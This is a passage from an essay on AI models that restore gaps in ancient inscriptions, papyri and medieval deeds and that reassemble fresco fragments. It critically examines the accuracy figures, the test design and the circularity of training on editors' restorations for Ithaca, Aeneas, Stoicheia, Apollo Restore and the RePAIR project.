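| Who restored the text | Character error rate | First answer right | Right answer in first 20 |
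|---|---|---|---|
| Historians alone | 59.6% | 25.3% | – |
| Pythia | 47.0% | 32.6% | 53.9% |
| Ithaca | 26.3% | 61.8% | 78.3% |
| Historians with Ithaca's list | 18.3% | 71.7% | – |

The historians were two graduate students with seven years of training, who could search the model's training texts for similar wording. They made about 50 restorations in two hours. Established specialists with more time would very likely have done better, and Assael and colleagues say that this was not a direct contest between people and machines.

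The last two rows are more useful. Ithaca's list included the right answer 78.3% of the time but ranked it first only 61.8% of the time, so a perfect judge choosing only from the list could have gained 16.5 points over Ithaca's first choice. The historians gained about ten, even though they got only a quarter of the gaps right on their own. The comparison is rough because they worked on a sample of the test texts.

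But in the remaining 22% of cases, all twenty answers on the list were wrong, and nothing on the screen marks those cases. A judge who trusts the list will pick whichever wrong answer seems most plausible.

### Aeneas and gaps of unknown length

Google DeepMind's team trained Aeneas on more than 176,000 Latin inscriptions from three large databases. The model takes both a photograph and the text of an inscription, but uses the photograph only to estimate the province. It restores missing words from the text alone, so a broken letter at the edge of a gap can inform the restoration only if a human editor has already transcribed it.

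The main addition in Aeneas is a search for parallels, inscriptions that resemble the damaged one in wording, formula, date or place. Aeneas converts each inscription into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers. It then retrieves the inscriptions whose embeddings are closest to that of the damaged one. Epigraphers, who study inscriptions, have always restored texts by looking for parallels, either from memory or by searching for strings of letters. Users can also look up a retrieved parallel and dispute it, which is difficult with only a probability.

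For gaps of up to ten characters, Google DeepMind reports that the right restoration is among the first twenty proposals 73% of the time. When the length of the gap is unknown, this falls to 58%, which suggests how much measuring the gap helps. On the Pilate stone, for example, the gap has room for about five letters, which favours a reading that mentions sailors over one that mentions deified emperors. Without that measurement, both readings would remain possible.

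In *AI for the ancient world* (2025), Trevor Evans, an ancient historian at Macquarie University in Sydney, calls this feature perhaps the most exciting part of Aeneas and probably the least useful for research. He considers it equivalent to speculative restoration by a human scholar, and just as able to lead unwary readers to unsafe conclusions. He values Aeneas's search for parallels much more.

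The developers answer that Aeneas offers starting points for research. Evans accepts this and credits them for being frank about it. The writer Jason Colavito, whom Whalen quotes in the online magazine The Debrief, agrees that the tool can be a useful starting point but adds that the developers do not say its results are definitive or even accurate.

Calling a proposal a starting point is reasonable if the user has a way to check it. Users can check whether the letters fit the space only if they know the length of the gap, so Evans's criticism seems right for restoring gaps of unknown length. The need to restore such gaps may also be smaller than it looks, at least for documents on parchment. *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* (Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues, 2026) tests several models, including Aeneas, on 1,184 medieval legal documents from Bologna, in which editors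 could estimate the length of 93% of the gaps.

### Twenty-three historians

The developers also tested Aeneas with 23 people who work with inscriptions, from master's students to professors. The participants restored and dated texts from 60 inscriptions that Aeneas had not been trained on, and identified where they came from. They worked under a time limit, first on their own and then using parallels from Aeneas, with or without its predictions.

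Evans reports that historians using Aeneas restored texts and identified where they came from better than either historians or Aeneas alone. The historians found the parallels Aeneas suggested useful as starting points in 90% of cases, and their confidence in the main tasks rose by 44%. One participant said the parallels had completely changed how they saw an inscription.

On average, then, confidence and accuracy rose together. This is reassuring, but the 44% average doesn't show whether historians also became surer of their wrong restorations, which an editor most needs to know. Suppose a historian restores 8 of 20 gaps correctly alone and 13 with the model. If the historian feels surer about all 20, average confidence and accuracy have both risen, but the historian is also surer of seven wrong restorations. Ruling this out requires measuring confidence separately for right and wrong answers,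 and above all for the gaps where the true text was not on the list.

Some of the historians' extra confidence may also come from having already thought about the problem, because they used Aeneas only after trying on their own. The 90% figure is their own judgement under time pressure, when any quick parallel saves work.

Aeneas shows uncertainty more clearly when it estimates dates. Its estimate for the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements, had a small peak around 10–1 BC and a larger one around AD 10–20, matching the two dates historians have debated. In Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*, Yannis Assael of Google DeepMind described this as a new way of "modeling historical uncertainty". An editor can easily print a range of dates but can fit only one wording into a gap in the text.

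### Where accuracy falls

In *Ithaca Revisited*, Locaputo, Brunello and colleagues (2026) compared Ithaca with GPT-5, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2025. Ithaca did substantially better, even though GPT-5 was given similar inscriptions and worked examples with each question. OpenAI has released much stronger models since then, so Ithaca's lead may have shrunk. Ithaca's accuracy also varies widely between texts. The paper found systematic strengths and weaknesses depending on the size and position of the gap and the inscription's origin and topic, so the overall accuracy of 62% isn't a reliable estimate for any particular stone.

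Four of the five researchers behind that comparison also did the computing for a University of Udine project that shows one of the weaknesses in detail. Zunino and Mignosa report that the project tested Ithaca on 930 Greek inscriptions from between 750 and 450 BC, about 18,000 words. Ithaca did significantly worse on these than its developers had reported for the whole collection. This is probably because most of the training texts are Hellenistic and Roman, with a peak around AD 160, while early Greek communities wrote in many local dialects and alphabets. For one dialect group, Arcado-Cypriot, too few inscriptions survive even to run the test. The Udine team, like Ithaca's developers, also simplified the spelling when cleaning the data, which makes the problem worse. For instance, the team removed the letter digamma, although its presence can help show where and when a text was written.

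The Udine team also tested Mixtral, an open general-purpose language model. One test text was a message scratched on a drinking cup around 500–480 BC, in which a man called Porkos gives the cup to his club. The team hid the verb "gives" and supplied three similar inscriptions as a guide. Mixtral predicted "the general". When the team added a worked example, it predicted "into". Anyone who reads Greek would reject both. Ithaca's mistakes are harder to catch because they tend to be real words of the right kind, like the "assembly" that it ranked below "alliance".

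Repetitive texts are easy for a model. Over 1,000 inscriptions from Delphi record the freeing of slaves in much the same words, and these were among the texts that Ithaca placed most reliably. Any of the others can fill a gap in the formula for the sale, but none can supply the freed person's name. Zhang and colleagues chose the Bologna documents partly because they combine fixed opening and closing formulas with particular details. They found that accuracy varied greatly with the part of the document and with whether the model knew the length of the gap, and concluded that the work can't be fully automated. The model is therefore most accurate in the formulas, where a wrong word does least harm. Dow drew the same distinction between restoring "it was resolved" and restoring a tribute payment.

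Newly discovered inscriptions are a harder test because they cannot have been in any model's training data. *Stoicheia* (Cullhed and Thörn Cleland, 2026) introduces a newer model of the same name and compares it with Ithaca and the Greek version of Aeneas on two sets of gaps. The first set came from inscriptions that Ithaca's developers had held out of training. The second had 4,111 gaps from six inscriptions that scholars edited after all the models' training data had been collected. The table shows how often each model's first answer was right.

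| Model | Inscriptions kept back from training | Newly edited inscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ithaca | 63.0% | 48.4% |
| Aeneas (Greek version) | 64.0% | 53.0% |
| Stoicheia | 74.5% | 64.4% |

Stoicheia scores highest on both tests, while the one-point difference between Ithaca and Aeneas in the first column could be chance. Every model does worse on the new texts, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the gaps were made differently in the two tests and six inscriptions are a small sample. A drop would be expected if the older inscriptions share more wording with the training data.

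All these tests use artificial gaps in surviving text. Real damage is harder to work with, and Cullhed and Thörn Cleland warn against using their error rates to predict how well the model will do on any particular damaged document. They also don't report calibration, meaning whether proposals given a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. The model always gives an answer, so without that information editors can't yet tell which answers to trust.

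### Training on earlier editors' guesses

Long before these models, Badian objected to Hammond's "to the king" in the Philippi inscription in his 1989 article *History from 'Square Brackets'*. Hammond replied that the gap before Alexander's name had to contain the word "to" and then a description of Alexander. If so, "king" follows almost automatically. Badian compared this to a conjuror forcing a card on his audience. He argued that "to" could just as well come directly before the name, with something else earlier in the gap. For example, the envoys might have gone "jointly to Alexander". He claimed only that other wordings were possible, not that his own was right.

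A ranked list of twenty proposals gives readers the alternatives that Badian wanted them to see, but the ranking depends on the training texts. Assael and colleagues needed as much text as possible, so they kept the words that earlier editors had supplied in square brackets and treated only unfilled gaps as missing text. If several editors have restored "to the king" in Macedonian inscriptions, a historian who finds the phrase at the top of the list could mistake the ranking for independent support, when it would partly reflect those editors' restorations.

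Supplements can also pass from one edition to the next for a long time. The main surviving copy of Draco's law on homicide, which the Athenians reinscribed on stone in the late fifth century BC, is badly damaged after its opening lines. In 1867 the scholar Köhler filled many of the gaps with the help of literary sources, but he gave no argument for his wording in one line. The standard edition a century later adopted much of his text. A model trained on such an edition learns from Köhler's supplements as well as from the surviving text.

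In the Bologna documents, editors supplied the missing words in half of all gaps, mostly where the gap was short or fell in a formula. The gaps they left open averaged 12.4 characters, against 10.2 for those they filled. If editors of inscriptions do the same, the supplements they add to the databases are more formulaic than the surviving text. This would be a milder version of the distortion seen with the 100 men called Dionysios.

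Some of the scoring has the same weakness. Assael and colleagues also ran Ithaca on an entire Athenian decree with 378 missing characters. The original letters are lost, so the team scored its predictions against a respected modern edition. Ithaca differed from the edition on 45 characters and Pythia on 74. The test therefore measures how often Ithaca matches the editors, which it did on 88% of the characters.

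Ithaca's developers anticipated this objection in their paper, citing the phrase "history from square brackets". They argue that circularity would be a problem only if Ithaca were presented as giving one objectively true answer, but it gives plausible suggestions for a scholar to weigh. They add that the supplements in the training data are the kind of result Ithaca is meant to produce, plausible suggestions that experts have accepted, and that its dating of inscriptions is no more circular than any scholar's.

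The first argument is sound, but it concerns how people should use the output, while the objection is about where the probabilities come from. The comparison with scholars is weaker. A careful scholar who collects parallels can set aside those that exist only in editors' brackets, as Badian did. Ithaca's probabilities mix both kinds of parallel, and a user can't separate them afterwards. A saliency map doesn't help, since it can highlight a word that an editor supplied.

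There is some evidence that a model's predictions can differ from the scholarship behind its training data, though it concerns dates rather than missing words. The collection gives a group of disputed Athenian decrees their traditional dates, before 446/5 BC. Assael and colleagues removed these decrees, trained Ithaca on everything else and used it to date them. Its predictions averaged 421 BC and were about five years from the later dates that recent scholars prefer, compared with about 27 years for the traditional dates.

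Cullhed and Thörn Cleland address a narrower part of the problem. They argue that for the roughly 80% of inscriptions Ithaca was trained on, any alternative it offers to an earlier restoration reflects that restoration, because the network may have memorised it. They therefore trained ten versions of their model, each leaving out a different tenth of the inscriptions, so that an editor can always choose one that was not trained on the text in question. They note that this version may still have been trained on an ancient commentary or a later paraphrase. It may also have learned the same editor's habits from supplements in the other nine tenths. If a model trained only on letters that survive on the stones ranked its suggestions for the same gap differently, that would show how much these habits matter.

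They also warn that fluent Greek from a model can acquire "unearned authority" when scholars adopt a supplement without argument and later cite it as if it rested on evidence. They reassure readers that classical scholars have dealt with forgeries and bold conjectures since antiquity and know the risks. The Philippi inscription and Draco's law give reason to doubt that this experience is enough, because experienced scholars relied on supplied words in both cases, with no machine involved.

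The parallels that Aeneas retrieves offer a partial remedy. A user can look up each parallel in a printed or online edition and see whether the matching words are on the stone or inside brackets. If they are all inside brackets, the parallel shows only what an earlier editor thought.

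## Restoring Greek papyri with a large language model

An epigrapher can often work out how many letters a gap held by measuring the damaged stone, but this is much harder for an editor of papyri. Most papyri are receipts, letters, contracts and tax records in quick, joined-up handwriting, and a scribe could squeeze ten letters into a space that looks big enough for four. Columns can change width within a single document, and if one side of the sheet has torn away, nobody knows how much text went with it. According to *Apollo Restore*, scholars have published less than a tenth of the surviving papyri, which leaves nearly a million documents unread.

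Apollo Restore introduced a model of the same name in September 2026. The paper's lead authors are Hope McGovern of the French company Mistral AI and Anna Dolganov of the Austrian Academy of Sciences. The model has 24 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. Its main rival for papyri is a model that the classicist Eric Cullhed built in 2024, two years before he and Thörn Cleland introduced Stoicheia. Cullhed started from Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it to follow an instruction that must include the number of missing letters. Apollo Restore accepts an exact number, a range or no number.

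### Writing the middle from both ends

Apollo Restore began as Mistral Small, a general language model that writes text from left to right. Because the evidence for filling a gap lies on both sides of it, the developers changed the order of the text. The model receives the part after the gap first, then the part before it, and then writes the missing middle. Suppose the word "with" were missing from the Theadelphia contract, where two parties "agreed with one another". The model would receive "one another", then "agreed", and would have to write "with".

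During training, the program corrects the model only on the missing middle and on a marker that shows where the middle ends. The model therefore learns when to stop as well as what to write, so it can work without a letter count. But the length of its answer is also a guess, and it depends on the gaps the model trained on. The developers trained an early version mostly on short gaps, and its restorations were six characters too short on average. They trained the final version on gaps of 1 to 25 characters in equal proportions.

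In training, the model received the exact length of the missing text 40% of the time, a range such as five to eight letters another 40%, and no length hint the remaining 20%. The developers made 15% of the hints wrong on purpose so that the model would not treat hints as strict rules.

When a document has several gaps, the model fills them from left to right, using each restoration as context for the next. The developers acknowledge that an early mistake can therefore lead to later ones. Badian had made a similar objection to Hammond's restoration of the Philippi inscription.

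### Editors' restorations in the training text

The model was trained on databases of documentary papyri, literary papyri and inscriptions, and on about 594 million words of Greek from printed books. The databases contain many restorations by modern editors, which raises the same worry about circularity as Ithaca's training data. *Apollo Restore* states that "the model never sees scholarly restorations during training". But the same passage explains that the developers first filled all existing restorations into the text, to get a clean base, and then cut new gaps in it.

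In a contract like the one from Theadelphia, this turns *[syn]ethento* into plain *synethento*, so the editor's three letters look like any others. If the program then hides the next word, the model uses the editor's letters as evidence for it. If the program hides *synethento* itself, the model has to reproduce the editor's wording to get a good score. In a discussion of dotted letters, the paper says that the hidden stretches are always "genuinely secure", but it does not explain whether a bracketed restoration counts as secure. Even if restorations are never hidden, they remain in the surrounding text.

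The claim is true only in the narrow sense that the program never shows the model an editor's gap together with the editor's solution. The developers had good reasons for this choice. There are only tens of thousands of such pairs, and most are one to three letters long, while cutting new gaps gives millions of examples of any length. But the model does learn from what editors wrote, and the developers list the biases it inherits from the editions as a limitation.

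In the main tests, doubtful letters also lose the dots that mark them, so the model receives these letters as if they were certain, as Ithaca and Cullhed's model do. This seems to matter less, because the score on documentary papyri fell by only about two percentage points when the developers hid all the doubtful letters around the gaps instead.

### How the choice of test changes the score

To measure accuracy, the developers hid stretches of known text in documents they had kept out of training. Earlier researchers had tested gaps of up to ten characters and given each gap equal weight. The developers argue that this inflates every model's score, because by their count gaps of one to three characters make up about 69% of the labelled test data, and specialists can fill those without help. They therefore calculated accuracy separately for each gap length from 1 to 20 characters and averaged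 the results.

A model's score can depend heavily on how it weights gap lengths. Suppose a model correctly restores 90% of gaps of up to three characters but only 10% of longer ones. If 69% of gaps are short, it restores about 65% of all gaps correctly. If each of the twenty gap lengths counts equally, its score is 22%, because only three of those lengths are short.

The table gives the real results for documentary papyri. Each figure shows how often the model's first answer was right.

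| Test | Apollo Restore | Cullhed's model |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps of 1–10 characters, each gap counted once | 60.3% | 30.2% |
| Lengths 1–20 counted equally, exact length given | 43.2% | 15.5% |
| Same, with length hints "50% wrong" | 39.8% | 13.9% |
| Same, with length hints "100% wrong" | 36.4% | 12.8% |
| Same, with no length given | 33.2% | – |

Without the gap's length, Apollo Restore keeps about three quarters of its accuracy and is still twice as accurate as Cullhed's model is when given the exact length. Oddly, it does better with a completely wrong length hint than with none. The wrong hints were probably close to the true length, but the paper does not define its percentages or report how far off the hints were.

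The developers say that Apollo Restore's advantage grows on the harder test. The ratio of the scores does grow, from 2 to 2.8, but the difference between them shrinks slightly, from 30 points to 28. Counting all lengths equally also suits a model trained on equal proportions of all lengths. The most useful figure for an editor is the accuracy at the length of the gap in question, and there Apollo Restore has a clear advantage. The accuracy of both rivals, Ithaca on inscriptions and Cullhed's model on papyri, falls towards zero somewhere beyond 8 to 14 characters, while Apollo Restore's declines more slowly.

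Short gaps don't explain the whole difference between the two tests. On literary papyri, the right answer was among the model's first twenty suggestions for 54.6% of gaps of up to ten characters. Over the full range of lengths, this fell to 35.0% when each gap counted once and 32.7% when each length counted equally. On inscriptions, the corresponding figures were 61.0%, 36.4% and 39.3%. Most of the fall therefore comes from including longer gaps. Equal weighting also raises the score for inscriptions, which could not happen if two thirds of those gaps were very short. The 69% figure better fits the editors' restorations, which the paper describes as overwhelmingly one to three characters long.

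The developers also tested general-purpose models on 200 gaps from documentary papyri. Given the exact length of each gap, Claude Opus 4.8 restored 15.1% correctly and GPT-5.1 restored 10.3%, compared with 44.7% for Apollo Restore. The developers call this a capability ceiling, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. They did not compare Apollo Restore with Stoicheia. They describe some of their figures as provisional, and an appendix gives 38.0% where the table gives 43.2% for what looks like the same test.

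### How the developers reached 77%

According to the paper's summary, specialists judged the model at least as good as human restorations in 77% of cases, though this figure does not come from a single experiment. The developers asked 20 papyrologists, epigraphists and philologists to judge proposals for real gaps without telling them where each proposal came from. In one part of the study, the scholars saw the three best proposals from Apollo Restore and the three best from Cullhed's rival model in random order. On documentary papyri, they chose Apollo Restore's in 59.0% of judgements and Cullhed's in 13.8%, and the rest were ties.

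In the other part, they compared Apollo Restore's first proposal with the published editor's restoration, but only where the two differed. They judged the model's version better in 16.0% of these comparisons and equal in 20.7%, which makes 36.7% together. The developers then added the gaps where the model and the editor agreed, which were 63.0% of all gaps in documentary papyri:

0.630 + 0.370 × 0.367 = 0.766

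For every 100 gaps, this gives the following picture.

| Outcome | Gaps out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The model gave the editor's wording | 63.0 |
| Scholars judged the two versions equal | 7.7 |
| Scholars preferred the model's version | 5.9 |
| Scholars preferred the editor's version | 20.4 |
| No verdict reported | 3.0 |

The first three rows add up to 77. More than four fifths of that total comes from gaps where the model agreed with the editor, which the scholars did not judge. In the remaining cases, they preferred the editor's restoration more than three times as often as the model's. The total also covers only documentary papyri, where the model does best. For inscriptions, the model agreed with the editor on 47.8% of gaps, and the scholars judged it at least as good in 36.5% of the rest, for a combined total of about 67%. The paper gives no such figure for literary papyri, because only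 one scholar judged them.

The agreement rate looks slightly inflated. The developers gave the model the exact length of each gap, but the original text of a real gap is lost, so the length had to come from the edition. If they used the length of the editor's restoration, they gave the model information about the answer it was supposed to match. If most of the editors' restorations are one to three letters long, many of the 63 are gaps that a specialist would fill without a computer. As with Ithaca, agreement with an editor is not independent evidence that the editor was right.

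The study measures plausibility, as its developers say, because nobody knows the true text of these gaps. In a building inscription from Roman Cyprus, "they erected it" is followed by an *e* and then a gap. The editor restored "from their own means" (*ek tōn idiōn*). Apollo Restore ranked "in year" (*etous*) first and the editor's wording second. Both are plausible, but the editor's wording identifies who paid for the building, while Apollo Restore's first choice is the beginning of a date.

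A separate timed experiment is better evidence that the tool is useful. The scholars restored texts with several gaps, half of them with Apollo Restore and half with only a database search. Without the model, they took a median of three minutes per text. The model saved them 1.3 minutes per text on average, though they were faster with it on only 11 of 20 texts. It also helped them notice clues they might have missed. In a tax receipt from Berenike on the Red Sea, the issuer's name is lost at the top, but a man named Germanos signed at the bottom. Only one of the four scholars working without the model restored the name. Both scholars who had the model restored it, because its first suggestion was Germanos and they could immediately check that against the signature.

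The scholars also found weaknesses. Two epigraphists noticed that the model tended to propose words more typical of papyri than of inscriptions. For example, it took *strōsin* to mean bedding in an inscription about paving a street. Without a length hint, it sometimes returned nothing because every candidate fell below its probability threshold. An empty answer is useful if it means the evidence is too thin, but the developers have not yet tested whether it does.

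### Wrong answers that a specialist would accept

Nobody can measure how often plausible restorations of real gaps are correct, because the true text is unknown. Zhang and colleagues made the same point in August 2026 when they explained why they would not score models against palaeographers' restorations of their medieval deeds from Bologna. Instead, they hid words in undamaged passages, choosing gap lengths that matched the real damage. None of the deeds had ever been publicly available, so no model could have seen them.

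A professional palaeographer then went through the models' wrong answers for five of the deeds and marked those that were acceptable in grammar and sense. When the models were given the length of the gap, the palaeographer accepted 13.3% of the wrong answers from Aeneas, which Zhang and colleagues had retrained on the deeds, and 23.6% of those from the general-purpose model DeepSeek. Zhang and colleagues conclude that automatic scores underestimate the models. That is fair if the aim is to give a palaeographer ideas, but the result is a warning for the accuracy of the record, because all of these acceptable answers were wrong.

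In one list of witnesses, a man's father was called Gierard. Aeneas suggested Dominic, Lambert and Rambert, all local names of the right length. In a deed of exchange, the people handing over land promise that they and "our heirs" (*heredibus*) will defend the recipients' title to it. Models also proposed "our successors" (*successoribus*) and "our brothers" (*fratribus*). Measuring the gap would rule out "successors", which is four letters too long, but "brothers" is exactly the right length and would change who had to keep the promise.

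Such details should be the hardest for a model to restore, while fixed legal phrases should be easy. Zhang and colleagues tested this by dividing the deeds into their standard parts. The table shows how often Aeneas's first answer was right.

| Part of the deed | Contents | Length known | Length unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Invocation of God, date | 68.4% | 37.9% |
| Closing | Place, witnesses, notary's signature | 52.7% | 27.1% |
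| Main text | The sale, gift or lease | 50.1% | 22.8% |
| Preparatory note | The notary's summary before drafting | 40.9% | 19.5% |
| All parts | | 50.7% | 24.1% |

The opening is clearly the easiest part, as expected, since it often starts with a set phrase such as "In the name of the holy and undivided Trinity". Zhang and colleagues also class the closing as formulaic, but it is only about three points easier than the main text when the length is known. Its set phrases surround the names of witnesses, which differ from deed to deed. The main text is also mixed, because the clauses about penalties and warranties are largely standard while the land and its boundaries are not. Dividing a deed into parts therefore separates formulas from facts only roughly. Even the 68% for the opening combines the invocation with the date, and a mistake in the date would matter much more.

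The preparatory notes are the most varied in wording. A fifth of the words in them occur only once, compared with 7% in the opening. They are also the rarest part. Only 44 of the 120 deeds in the test set had one, while more than 100 had each of the other parts. The models may have done badly on the notes partly because they had fewer of them to learn from, but Zhang and colleagues could not separate this effect from that of the varied wording.

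Knowing the gap's length mattered even more than the type of passage. Without it, the best model, a Latin one called LaTa, gave the right first answer only 24.9% of the time, about half of Aeneas's score with the length. On these deeds, then, measuring the gap helps more than switching from one good model to another. Apollo Restore lost much less without a length hint, perhaps because it trained on gaps with no hint or a false one. The two studies used different languages and tests, though, so the comparison is loose.

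Long gaps remain difficult. Aeneas's first answer was right for 72.3% of gaps of up to seven characters but only 29.1% of longer ones. The right answer was among its top ten proposals for only 35.0% of the longer gaps, so a list of suggestions gives an editor little help with most of them.

*Apollo Restore* has no similar breakdown for Greek. The scholars who tried the model said it handled formulas inconsistently, which is surprising if formulas are the easy part. It also did not always follow a document's own spelling. The developers plan to let the model look up parallel passages, as Aeneas does for inscriptions.

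### Three readings of one line

The developers also tried the model on PHerc. 1667, the Herculaneum scroll. Its text came out after they had compiled their training data, so the model could not have memorised it. The scroll's author was apparently a Stoic, who wrote about whether and how people can become morally perfect. The developers write that Apollo Restore "improves the published reading", and their one worked example concerns a word in column 11.

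In the June edition, Angelotti and colleagues print line 8 with the letters *po*, three illegible letters, and then *ōs pephykamen*, "we are by nature". They translate the passage as "For/towards each of these things in this way ... we are by nature ...", omitting the damaged word. In their notes they suggest *ponērōs*, with a question mark. The illegible letters are not in square brackets because the papyrus survives there with some ink. An editor can therefore check a suggestion against the ink, but Apollo Restore works only from the surrounding transcribed letters and treats the place as an ordinary gap.

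| Reading | Letters between *po* and *ōs* | Translation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| πονηρῶς (*ponērōs*) | 3 | "we are by nature base" | The edition's notes |
| ποικίλως (*poikilōs*) | 4 | "we are by nature diverse" | Apollo Restore's first proposal |
| ποιεῖν ὡς (*poiein hōs*) | 4 | "to do as is in our nature" | Apollo Restore's second proposal |

The letter count only weakly favours the editors' suggestion. Both other readings contain two iotas, which are narrow, so four letters might fit where the editors counted three.

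The three readings give the author quite different views of human nature. If people are by nature base, then wisdom has to correct what nature gave them. This is hard to reconcile with column 17, where the author warns that we will not grasp what we are looking for if we depart from our own nature. But the author may be reporting someone else's opinion in the damaged line, since the revised translation has "according to him/it" a few lines before the damaged word. If people are by nature diverse, that explains why they respond differently to the same things, and nature is neither good nor bad. In the third reading, nature is a standard for how to act. This would fit a Stoic author best, since the Stoics held that the goal of life was to live in agreement with nature.

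The developers argue against *ponērōs* on grounds of Greek usage. In support of their model's first proposal, they note that *poikilos*, the adjective behind *poikilōs*, and its variants occur 44 times in 28 Herculaneum papyri, 23 of them by Philodemus. But Philodemus was an Epicurean of the first century BC, while Angelotti and colleagues date PHerc. 1667 to the late third or early second century BC and place it in a Stoic context. His vocabulary is weak evidence of how a Stoic wrote a century or more earlier.

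The developers do not choose *poikilōs* either. They prefer *poiein hōs*, but it doesn't fit the printed text, because line 7 has *ta* ("the things") and the grammar of the two lines then clashes with the phrase that follows. Changing *ta* to *to* makes the Greek regular, with the meaning "for doing each thing in this way as is in our nature, and for doing these things". The model returned *poiein hōs* only after the developers made this one-letter change to its input.

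In its appendix, *Apollo Restore* credits the scroll's editors with suggesting both *poiein hōs* and *to*, and it therefore presents the model's second proposal as a match with the editors. But in both the June version and the revised one, the editors' notes to column 11 give only *ponērōs*, with a question mark. The developers may have used another draft. Going by the two published versions, neither of the model's two reported proposals matches the editors' suggestion, and *poiein hōs* is a new conjecture.

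The developers' version also requires the editors to have misread line 7. The June edition prints the *a* of *ta* without a dot, which means the editors considered the letter certain. The developers write that the published images strongly support their version of the whole passage, but they do not examine the traces letter by letter. The revised edition leaves the word untranslated, and its editors call their transcription preliminary.

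*Poiein hōs* may well be right. It is grammatical and consistent with Stoicism, but so was *ton logon*, which the same editors suggested for column 16 in June and had to drop when they looked at the ink again. The ink in line 8 could also narrow the choice, because the third letter of the damaged word is a nu in *ponērōs* and an iota in both of the other readings.

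## Filling losses in frescoes and murals

An editor who doubts a word in a Herculaneum scroll can go back to the traces of ink. A hole in a painted wall usually has no traces of paint to check, because the plaster that carried the paint has fallen off. Sometimes the plaster survives in pieces, and people or machines can put the original paint back in place. Otherwise a model can only generate new paint. The results can look much alike, but archaeologists can check a proposed join against the broken edges and the back of the plaster, which they cannot do for generated paint.

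### Matching broken plaster at Pompeii

The eruption of AD 79 damaged the ceiling frescoes in the House of the Painters at Work at Pompeii, and Second World War bombs shattered them. About 16,000 fragments are available. From 2021 to 2025, RePAIR, an EU-funded project coordinated by Ca' Foscari University of Venice, tried to reassemble such frescoes with AI and a robot.

Tsesmelis, Palmieri and colleagues (2024) describe in *Re-assembling the past* how archaeologists reassemble fresco fragments by hand. They compare the mortar layers, the traces of adhesion on the back, the tool strokes left from smoothing the plaster, the painter's preparatory lines and the picture itself. They build small clusters first and extend them until no more fragments fit. The RePAIR team scanned 1,070 fragments to an accuracy of 0.08 mm, and the archaeologists' 117 solved groups, of 2 to 44 fragments each, became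 the ground truth for testing software. This ground truth is partial, because nobody knows what the whole ceiling looked like, and the scheme the archaeologists identified for one fresco allows more than one arrangement.

The software starts by scoring pairs. In the version that Safaei, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Jigsaw Puzzles in the Wild*, tested, the score for two fragments in a given position combines the fit of their outlines, the match between their motifs and the continuity of lines across the break. The program then gives every fragment a probability for each place and angle it could occupy. At each step it calculates how well each place agrees with the likely places of the other fragments, and updates the probability:

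new probability = old probability × score of this place ÷ average score of all places

Suppose a fragment has two possible places, each with a probability of 0.5, and their scores are 3 and 1. The average score is 2, so the probability of the first place rises to 0.75. If the scores stay the same, it rises to 0.9 at the next step. The process settles when no fragment, moved on its own, would score higher in another place. Wrong placements that support one another can also meet this condition, so the program can settle on a false arrangement.

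The program did badly on three groups of real fragments. Safaei and colleagues then let a person pause it, drag fragments into place and lock the ones that looked right, and the program recalculated the rest. The position score below measures overlap with the archaeologists' solution, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Group | Score, program alone | Score, program with a person | Time with a person | Time by hand in the same software |
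|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.311 | 0.909 | 336 s | 500 s |
| 3 | 0.315 | 0.877 | 290 s | 350 s |
| 39 | 0.197 | 0.906 | 267 s | 460 s |

The accuracy gain clearly came from the person's input. The time savings, between 17% and 42%, are harder to interpret, because Safaei and colleagues give no accuracy score for the work done by hand. They also don't report how many people took part or whether they had already seen the archaeologists' solution. Someone who has seen it can easily lock the right pieces, but there is no known solution for the thousands of fragments that no one has placed yet.

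In *Fix the Match, Not the Solver*, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested such programs on artificial puzzles with worn edges to find their weak point. When they replaced the pair scores with perfect ones, 1 for true neighbours and 0 for everything else, every search method they tried, even the simplest, solved every puzzle. The difficulty therefore lies in judging whether two worn pieces belong together. Most earlier scores compare the edges, which erosion destroys first, so Alali and Ben-Shahar trained a small network to compare the interiors of the pieces instead. On nine-piece puzzles with wide gaps, it ranked the right neighbour first 80.1% of the time, against 50.8% for the best earlier method.

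These puzzles are much easier than reassembling a ruined ceiling, because the pieces come from one picture and lie on a regular grid. Shahar, Elkin and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *The Missing GAP*, made a more realistic set by training a model on the outlines of 958 RePAIR fragments and cutting museum images into similar shapes. The artificial fragments are within 1% of the real ones in average area, but their outlines are smoother than real breaks. The new pair score also did well on this set, though its puzzles still have only 9 or 25 pieces.

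Some puzzle-solving programs use an image model to paint the worn strip around each piece, then match the painted edges. Alali and Ben-Shahar found that this worked less well on 49-piece puzzles than comparing only what survived. A likely reason is that the model extends each piece with a plausible continuation, so the new edge contains no information about the actual neighbour.

### What the robot did

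Once the archaeologists, working with the software, had settled on an arrangement, the program sent it to a platform with two robotic arms and soft hands. The University of Bonn (2025) reports that its researchers' algorithms calculated how the arms should move to pick up and put down the fragments safely. Marcello Pelillo, who led RePAIR, says in *Intelligent robotics helps piece together the past*, an article from the European Commission's research news service, CORDIS, that wrong joins or too much handling can cause irreversible damage. The team therefore made replicas for the robot to handle in tests.

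The partners describe the outcome differently. The Lamarr Institute's *RePAIR brings Pompeii’s frescoes back to life*, from one of the German partners, reports placement to the millimetre and "significant fresco ensembles" physically reconstructed. The Archaeological Park of Pompeii's *Pompeii, RePAIR* (2025) describes only a prototype that passed first tests on site and may help archaeologists in the future. Neither says how many original fragments the robot placed. Ca’ Foscari University of Venice's *RePAIR* also calls the system a prototype and describes archaeologists pointing out its mistakes. The cautious accounts fit the test results better, because the matching program did poorly without help.

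Pelillo also told the park that large gaps will remain in any reconstruction, because the recovered pieces are often only part of the original work. Some software tries to fill these gaps while reassembling the pieces. Shahar and colleagues describe a puzzle solver that generates missing pieces as it places the existing ones, and NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *NYU Researchers Are Building AI to Piece Together Broken Archaeological Finds* announces AI tools that join broken pottery, bones and stone tools and fill in missing parts. A user of such a tool would need to know which parts it had placed and which it had generated.

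### Painting into a hole

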